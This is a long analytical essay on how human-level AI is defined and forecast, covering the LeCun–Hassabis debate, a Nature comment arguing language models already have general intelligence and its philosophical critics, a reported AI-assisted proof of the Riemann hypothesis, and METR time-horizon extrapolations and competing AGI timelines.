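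The paper acknowledges that it doesn't precisely define utility or how to decide which tasks are important. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as options, but leaves the choice to other work because it treats the question as largely separate from its argument. But the same gap makes OpenAI's definition hard to assess, and the set of useful tasks will keep growing. The definition also sets no threshold for speed, so a machine that took thirty years to surpass people at each task would technically qualify. Chollet's definition is more complete here because it at least accounts for prior knowledge and practice.

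### Can language models get there?

LeCun's doubts about large language models are separate from his views on generality. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to pursue a different approach. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying at Davos in January that "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs." He thinks language models have succeeded so well because language is easy compared with the physical world.

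LeCun and Manyika discuss LeCun's reasons in more detail. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but it can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants machines to ignore unpredictable details and make predictions about a simplified, abstract description of the scene. A machine watching a glass fall should predict that it will break, without trying to predict the position of each splinter. This would give the machine a "world model", which predicts how an action would change the world, and it could then plan by comparing the results of different actions. He says a pure language model has to be trained for all the situations it may encounter and produces nonsense when it gets an unfamiliar question.

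He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word-sized piece of text, or token, has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right is

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

With one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. AI agents now often finish day-long software jobs that require writing a lot of text, so they must make errors much less often than this or be able to recover from them.

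GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is also awkward for LeCun. He could answer that Astra isn't a pure language model, since he already makes an exception for systems that generate many answers and pick the best. But each exception narrows his prediction. His claims about the physical world are easier to test. At Davos he pointed out that we have systems that can pass the bar exam but no domestic robots.

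Hassabis agrees with more of this than the exchange on X suggests. At Davos he said AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, keep learning over time, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. In February he added consistency, because models that win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad still make elementary mistakes. "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said, according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science*. AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026) reports that by June he doubted that models that improve themselves using only text and code would lead to AGI, because intelligence has to understand the physical world.

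Both men therefore want world models, but Hassabis wants to combine them with language and image models. "We need to converge them all into one big model," he said in a podcast quoted in The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun*. LeCun and his co-authors prefer various specialized modules. This is a real engineering disagreement, which comparing the performance of the two kinds of system could settle.

### The Einstein test

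Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed testing for it by training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a different version of the test, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the target.

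The test has the advantage that physicists already know the right answer. It also checks whether a machine can come up with important new ideas as well as prove existing conjectures, an ability Hassabis thinks is missing from AI's recent successes in mathematics. But the cutoff matters because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable by 1911, so a machine with that material would have a good start. The testers would also have to keep later physics out of the training data and avoid hinting at the answer in their questions.

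This is an extremely strict test of *human-level* intelligence, since almost nobody could pass it. A machine could fall short of Einstein and still have human-level intelligence. Passing would be remarkable, but wouldn't show that the machine could remember a colleague's name or plan a week's work, which Hassabis's definition also requires.

### What they said later in 2026

Hassabis moved his forecast much closer during 2026. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years. By June his forecast was three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The earliest date in his range moved from about 2031 to late 2028 in nine months. In August he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told colleagues that AGI felt "close at hand", according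 to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

Hassabis seems to have changed his mind about the machines rather than adopted an easier definition. He said in February that his definition had never changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. If anything, it has become stricter, since in 2024 he required only that a system be able to do "pretty much any" cognitive task.

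In May, LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes his paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

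In October, 程 described LeCun as hoping, at best, to show within five years that his approach is on the right path. If Hassabis's forecast is right, AGI will probably arrive before then. That wouldn't necessarily prove LeCun wrong about language models, because the system Hassabis has in mind would also include a world model.

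## The argument in Nature that human-level AI already exists

Hassabis and LeCun disagree about how to build human-level machines, but both think nobody has built one yet. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that large language models already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". The four work at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist (not the Bergen who tested GPT-4.5) and David Danks a philosopher and data scientist. Some of their critics think the models are less capable than the four claim. Other critics, who are harder to answer, accept the performance but deny that it shows intelligence.

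### The argument step by step

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes much of the comment, and Erika Johnson summarizes it for the university. The argument has six steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, so a definition that no individual person could meet is wrong.
2. General intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superintelligence. It doesn't require similarity to humans either, because the brain is only one possible design for a mind.
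3. What it does require is enough breadth and depth of ability. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
4. We judge other people's intelligence from their behavior, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
5. The behavior of current models is at least as good as the evidence we accept from people.
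6. Current models therefore have general intelligence.

For the fifth step, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people could meet it |

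The rule in the first step is a good one, and it counts against Hassabis's Einstein test and against comparing one machine with a whole workforce. But it doesn't show that current models qualify, because nearly everyone has some abilities that the models lacked. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and a definition that required such memory would exclude very few people.

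Chen and colleagues could reply that someone with severe amnesia is still intelligent. David Duffy makes a similar point on Daily Nous, comparing the models' gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. But amnesia shows only that a mind can do without new memories, and paralysis shows only that it can do without movement. It doesn't follow that a mind can lack new memories, movement, goals of its own and quick learning all at once.

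### Four objections and their answers

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, several of them in a few sentences. To the objection that language models have no model of the world, they reply that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this standard, a system has a world model if it knows that a glass will break on a stone floor but not on a mattress. This is a fair answer to people who think models only repeat sentences they have read. But LeCun means an internal description that a machine uses to plan, and a machine might answer questions about glasses without one. Ali Hasan, commenting on the post, adds that Chen and colleagues ignore John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which somebody who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. If Searle is right that this person understands nothing,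 correct answers can't establish understanding.

Chen and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that models have no bodies. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Will Conner replies that the serious version of the objection is about whether a system can get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking could. AI agents can now do this too, at least on a computer, where they run code, read the error messages and try again.

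Daniel Story noticed that the definition shifts here. The comment starts from a common definition of AGI, which requires that a machine can do "almost all" of the cognitive tasks that people can. Controlling one's movements is arguably one of those tasks, but when critics ask for it, Chen and colleagues accuse them of anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling, since the definition itself refers to humans. He says a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI as Chen and colleagues first described it.

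Story is right, but Chen and colleagues could keep their conclusion and easily fix the problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as several other definitions do. The comment also makes a more serious shift, from "almost all" cognitive tasks to "sufficient" breadth and depth, which is a lower standard. Its conclusion depends on the lower standard, because AI systems in early 2026 failed most freelance projects that take a professional a few days, and therefore could not do almost all of the cognitive tasks that people can.

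Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but only when someone consults it. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects that people believed the oracle had purposes of its own and was choosing to wait. The commenter argues that nobody has specified the task in a really new situation, and that if the user has to work out what is worth doing, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another commenter answers that AI companies probably chose to make models this way because they don't want their products to develop unpredictable goals.

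The oracle example is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires choosing one's own ultimate goals, because an employee who only does what the boss asks can still be very intelligent. It is less convincing about smaller goals. An intelligent employee can turn a vague request into a plan and notice when the plan is failing, and long projects test both abilities.

The weakest of their four answers is about learning. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is just as good as someone who took one. That is true of chess, but if both then took up Go, the fast learner would probably do better, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is much of what "general" means. Elisa Freschi also thinks the gap between an infant and a language model is far too large for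 the comparison.

Later evidence supports Chen and colleagues better than the chess master example does. In September, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed. Its training still used far more data than any child gets, so the objection now applies more to how companies train a model than to what the finished model can learn.

### Maudlin's lookup table

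Chen and colleagues think it is a double standard to look inside machines when we don't look inside people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on both blogs, thinks the standard is the same but that we know different things about people and machines.

He begins with an old counterexample, a hypothetical table that lists every possible typed conversation with a good reply next to each one. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, and the people who filled in the table would deserve the credit.

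Nobody could build such a table. Even if it covered only messages of 100 characters, from a set of 30 characters, it would need

$$30^{100}\approx 5\times10^{147}$$

entries, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the point is conceptual: if an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, then producing them is not what intelligence is.

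This refutes anyone who defines intelligence as a kind of behavior. But the fourth step of the argument needs only the weaker claim that behavior is good evidence of intelligence, and good evidence can mislead in strange cases. Maudlin argues separately against the weaker claim. When we infer intelligence from behavior, we look for the best explanation, so we should use everything we know, including how the behavior came about. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but not if we know that many people have spent a lot of time making imitation fruit.

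Probability theory supports him. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that a student understands a subject, $B$ a perfect exam paper, and $K$ what we know about how the student produced it. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid B,K)}{P(\neg I\mid B,K)}=\frac{P(I\mid K)}{P(\neg I\mid K)}\times\frac{P(B\mid I,K)}{P(B\mid\neg I,K)}.$$

Suppose students who understand the subject have a 90 percent chance of a perfect exam score. Students who don't understand it have a 1 percent chance in a supervised room, but an 80 percent chance if they can use a phone. A perfect score then multiplies the odds that a student understands the subject by 90 in the supervised room, but only by about 1.1 with a phone.

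A language model has trained on a huge number of questions and their answers, so in an ordinary exam it resembles the student with the phone. Maudlin's argument therefore weakens much of the evidence for the expert level. It applies less to problems whose answers nobody had written down before, because a phone wouldn't have helped with those.

Maudlin would not accept even that evidence. When another commenter asked whether something that works very differently from a person could ever do well enough to count as intelligent, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." In his view, we call others intelligent when we have good reason to think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do. He would more readily call a silicon-based alien intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But a similar history is weak evidence of similar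 thinking, since an alien's mind might work no more like ours than a language model does.

### One black box or two?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) also objects to treating people and models alike. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work, so intelligence is the only explanation we have of what people do. But engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token through statistical optimization. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behavior without adding intelligence. To establish that a system is AGI, in his view, somebody would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he accepts that it is often hard to trace how a model arrived at a particular output,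 but says that this makes the model complex rather than mysterious.

The letter is right that we know more about where models come from. However, no machine could pass its test, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained completely how brains produce speech, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent either.

The known principle also explains less than Vannacci suggests. "It predicts the next token" describes what training rewarded, much as "it helped our ancestors reproduce" describes what shaped the brain. Neither statement explains how a model or a person solves a particular problem. The first is also incomplete, because companies now train models by rewarding them for correct answers and proofs too. Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to Vannacci or their other critics. But Leon Bergen had already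 told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the explanation is complete.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that very different processes can lead to the same behavior. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

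That is a good reason to be careful with a model's judgments. It is a weaker argument against relying on behavior, because expressing confidence is also behavior. The researchers found the difference by testing more of what the models do, and Chen and colleagues could respond by asking for better tests.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises the problem of circularity. Companies build language models to sound like thinking people, so sounding like one is little evidence of thought. This objection is strong against the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed by playing a character, but weaker for tasks such as coding, where sounding right isn't enough. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

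### Feser on simulated intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks the whole discussion of evidence is a mistake. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. When we say that they only simulate magic, we are making a conceptual point about conjurors' methods, not offering the best explanation of what the audience saw. Feser thinks the claim that AI only simulates intelligence is conceptual in the same way. One reader summarizes his view as being that the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts and reasoning logically, and that skill at mathematics or language merely follows from it.

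Several readers asked whether this means there are things computers will never do because they lack intelligence. One of Feser's defenders replied that behavior has nothing to do with it. If that is right, Feser's argument doesn't contradict anyone's forecast of which jobs machines will take over or what harm they might do.

The comparison with magic also obscures the fact that a machine that goes through the motions of proving a theorem has proved it, whereas a magician who pretends to saw an assistant in half hasn't done so. Whatever the machine lacks must therefore be something other than the result. Feser needs a separate argument that no computer could have it, and he refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a more detailed treatment.

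### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says in effect that the number of primes below $x$ never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of $x$. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than OpenAI's solution from September.

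The Riemann proof is difficult enough to belong at Chen and colleagues' superhuman level, since mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years. But Claude had human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore doesn't quite match the milestone of AI solving such a problem without further human input, which Grace and colleagues' respondents expected only after 2047.

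It is also debatable whether the proof is a *revolutionary* breakthrough, because it hasn't yet changed how mathematicians think. They now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't know why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

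Chen and colleagues did not need this result under their own rule, because a definition of general intelligence that required it would exclude nearly everyone. But it does weaken some of their critics' objections. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were unimpressed by AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than depth, which is not true of the Riemann hypothesis. They also thought the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques, and it will be hard to tell whether this one does until somebody can follow it. One commenter on Leiter Reports, who turned out to be wrong within the year, saw no reason to expect that language models would ever produce original proofs, arguing that they could only interpolate between things they had seen.

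The proof shows depth in one field, though, and the argument in *Nature* also requires breadth. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, gives an example from law, where models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from judges' written opinions, which often leave out the judges' real reasons, such as political preferences. Success in mathematics has little bearing on this, because a written proof has to contain all of its reasons.

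### What could change the other critics' minds

The Riemann proof gives some critics no reason to change their minds about intelligence. Maudlin has said that no output would be enough, and the proof is an output. Vannacci can say that the known mechanism generated every line, and Feser can call the proof a better simulation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), published a month before the proof, argues that AGI is impossible and that methodological audits undermine the evidence from benchmarks.

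*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes between arguments against attributing minds to language models. Some rely on the models' failures to generalize, and new successes, such as proving theorems, can answer them. Others rely on the models' causal history, which those successes don't change. Critics should therefore respond differently depending on which kind of argument they make.

Evidence about a model's inner workings would be more relevant to Maudlin's objection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioral evidence from two kinds of internal evidence. Suppose a model has learned a board game only from lists of moves. If it makes legal moves, that is behavioral evidence that it keeps track of the board. If researchers can read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, they have representational evidence. If they then alter that activity so that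 a piece seems to have moved, and the model changes its next move accordingly, they have mechanistic evidence that it uses this representation of the board.

Mechanistic evidence is the strongest of these kinds of evidence but is still scarce, and the internal evidence for world models comes from limited domains such as board games. Even if researchers could trace how Claude arrived at its suggestion to Alpöge, Maudlin would want to know whether a mathematician's brain does something similar, and he admits that we don't understand how our brains do it. For Vannacci, such research might even count against calling the machine intelligent, because the more fully it explained the proof, the less would be left for intelligence to explain.

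## Short and long timelines drawn from the same evidence

Some forecasters agree fairly closely about what machines can do today but disagree by more than a decade about when machines will match people. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, forecast in November 2026 that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers within about a year. Ege Erdil, who follows the same benchmarks, thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before it. These forecasters disagree more about what high benchmark scores lead to than about the scores themselves.

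### Five forecasts

| Forecaster | Milestone | Latest forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors | AI that could replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | Kokotajlo: 50 percent before 2029 (August 2026) |
| *AI 2027* authors | AI that beats top experts at virtually every task | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 (November 2026) | |
| Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Perhaps one to two years away (January 2026) | Perhaps as early as 2026 (October 2024) |
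| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 (November 2026) | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (earlier in 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 (November 2026) | 2045 or later (2025) |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Transformative economic effects | Over decades, with no date for AGI (2025) | |

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, describes a scenario in which companies build AI that programs better than people, use it to automate AI research, and have superintelligence by about the end of 2027. The authors then pushed their own forecasts later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved them earlier, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit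 that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each much faster than a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he pointed to years of steady improvement as companies scaled up training, and to AI's growing share of the work of building its successors. His definition excludes physical labor but sets a very high standard for everything else, so the AI he describes is closer to superintelligence, as most definitions have it, than to a typical office worker.

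Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that AGI was not imminent because models couldn't learn on the job as an employee does. He changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company trying to automate work. He has argued that jobs require abilities that benchmarks barely measure, such as staying on course over long projects, and that AI research needs so much computing power that better AI researchers alone won't speed it up enormously. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, he gave a median of 2040, which is still earlier than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues' respondents gave for machines doing every task.

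In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, as people build applications and reorganize their work around them. They don't forecast a date for AGI because they doubt that any single level of capability would set off sudden economic change.

The dates make the disagreement look larger than it is because they refer to different milestones. Erdil also gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. *AI 2027* gives a similar system at least a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The two sides would bet differently, but neither considers the other's outcome remote.

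### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Much of the debate uses one measurement, METR's 50 percent time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. This length measures how hard the task is, not how long the machine works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

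To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If a task takes people $t$ hours, a simplified version of the curve gives the system's chance of success as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}.$$

$H$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the chance of success is one half, and $\beta$ is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Some news stories, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), described this as about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working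 days.

A system with a 27-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of 27-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who had it retry a failed task would often see it fail again.

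How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described an earlier set with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

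### From 27 hours to a year's work

If the trend continues, the number of months until the horizon reaches $T$ hours is

$$m=3.6\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{27}\right).$$

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled only about every seven months, so the dates are worth working out at that rate as well.

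| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months, or September 2027 | 18 months, or mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, or autumn 2028 | 43 months, or mid-2030 |

If the true horizon today were 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, the dates in the faster column would move by only about four months. But a return to the old doubling time would delay the year-long horizon by almost two years.

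Forecasts of the trend have been both too low and too high. *METR time horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizable part of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. By November 2026 the pace had not slowed. But Ajeya Cotra of METR expected too much progress in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. After seeing a model solve 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The 27-hour result is very close to that level, although METR's new tasks are harder.

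Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Below about 2 minutes and above about 30, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple. That is mildly reassuring for anyone extrapolating from 27 hours, but very few people have spent a month on a test task, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for tasks that long.

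### What the extrapolation leaves out

A system with a month-long horizon at 50 percent success would still be unreliable. On the curve above with $\beta=1$, a system with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of just under 7 hours at 80 percent and 16 minutes at 99 percent. At the current rate, systems would reach a month-long horizon at 99 percent in the second half of 2029, two years after reaching one at 50 percent. METR has too few short tasks to measure 99 percent reliability, but it expects the trend at that level to resemble the trends at other success rates. If the trend held, unreliability would therefore delay human-level AI by a few years, but it wouldn't by itself justify a date in the 2040s.

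METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment that METR added. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best recent models have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, but METR expects trends on such tasks to be hard to establish.

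Ordinary office work can expose the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam's figures imply that, at 80 percent success, the horizon for real research tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam contrasts these with 26.7 hours, an estimate of what METR's test would have shown at 80 percent success for the best model in September. That estimate is probably too high, because METR found 27 hours in November at only 50 percent success. Even when Naam compares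 estimates for the same models, the test horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would be only 18 months behind horizons on the tests. A long timeline therefore requires horizons on real work to grow more slowly, not just start lower. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon did grow far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But this record covers only four months at one company, and critics replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

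METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at tasks outside software, including driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system that could do a year's programming might therefore manage only a couple of hours of some other job. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Training a model to negotiate or manage a team is harder because a program cannot easily check the results.

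### Good predictions from both camps

Epoch AI compared the forecasts of the 421 respondents to the survey about 2025 with the year's results on five benchmarks. People with short and long timelines did about equally well. If those with short timelines understood AI better, one might have expected their forecasts to be more accurate.

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
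| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the others did. The others were slightly more accurate overall, but that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

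According to Epoch AI, an important difference between Lifland and Erdil is how much they infer about human-level AI from benchmark scores. Each new record score may therefore do little to narrow their disagreement.

The comparison is less informative about Erdil's own forecasts, because 90 percent of respondents expected such machines by 2040. Most respondents with "long" timelines still expected them sooner than Erdil did in 2025.

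### From capable machines to a changed economy

Patel once said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict." Revenue is some evidence against the second claim. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. They were earning $30.4 billion, so customers evidently found the models more useful than this optimistic group had expected.

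Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this. A company can buy access to a model in an afternoon but take years to redesign its work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person to take responsibility. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and only later changed the building's layout. On this view, a machine with a year-long time horizon in 2028 could still have modest economic effects in 2035.

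Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate disagreement about machines from disagreement about their effects. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the US economy under each. If person $i$ gives scenario $s$ a probability of $p_{is}$ and expects growth of $g_{is}$ in it, their overall forecast should be

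$$F_i=\sum_s p_{is}\,g_{is}.$$

Two people's overall growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is or about how much growth it would bring. Suppose progress can only be rapid or ordinary, and everyone expects 2.5 percent growth if it is ordinary. If two people both expect 4 percent growth under rapid progress, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 50 percent, their forecasts are 2.65 and 3.25 percent. If instead both give it a 30 percent chance, but one expects 3 percent growth and the other 10 percent, their forecasts are 2.65 and 4.75 percent.

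Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI. The average economist gave a 61.4 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress. Yet even under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

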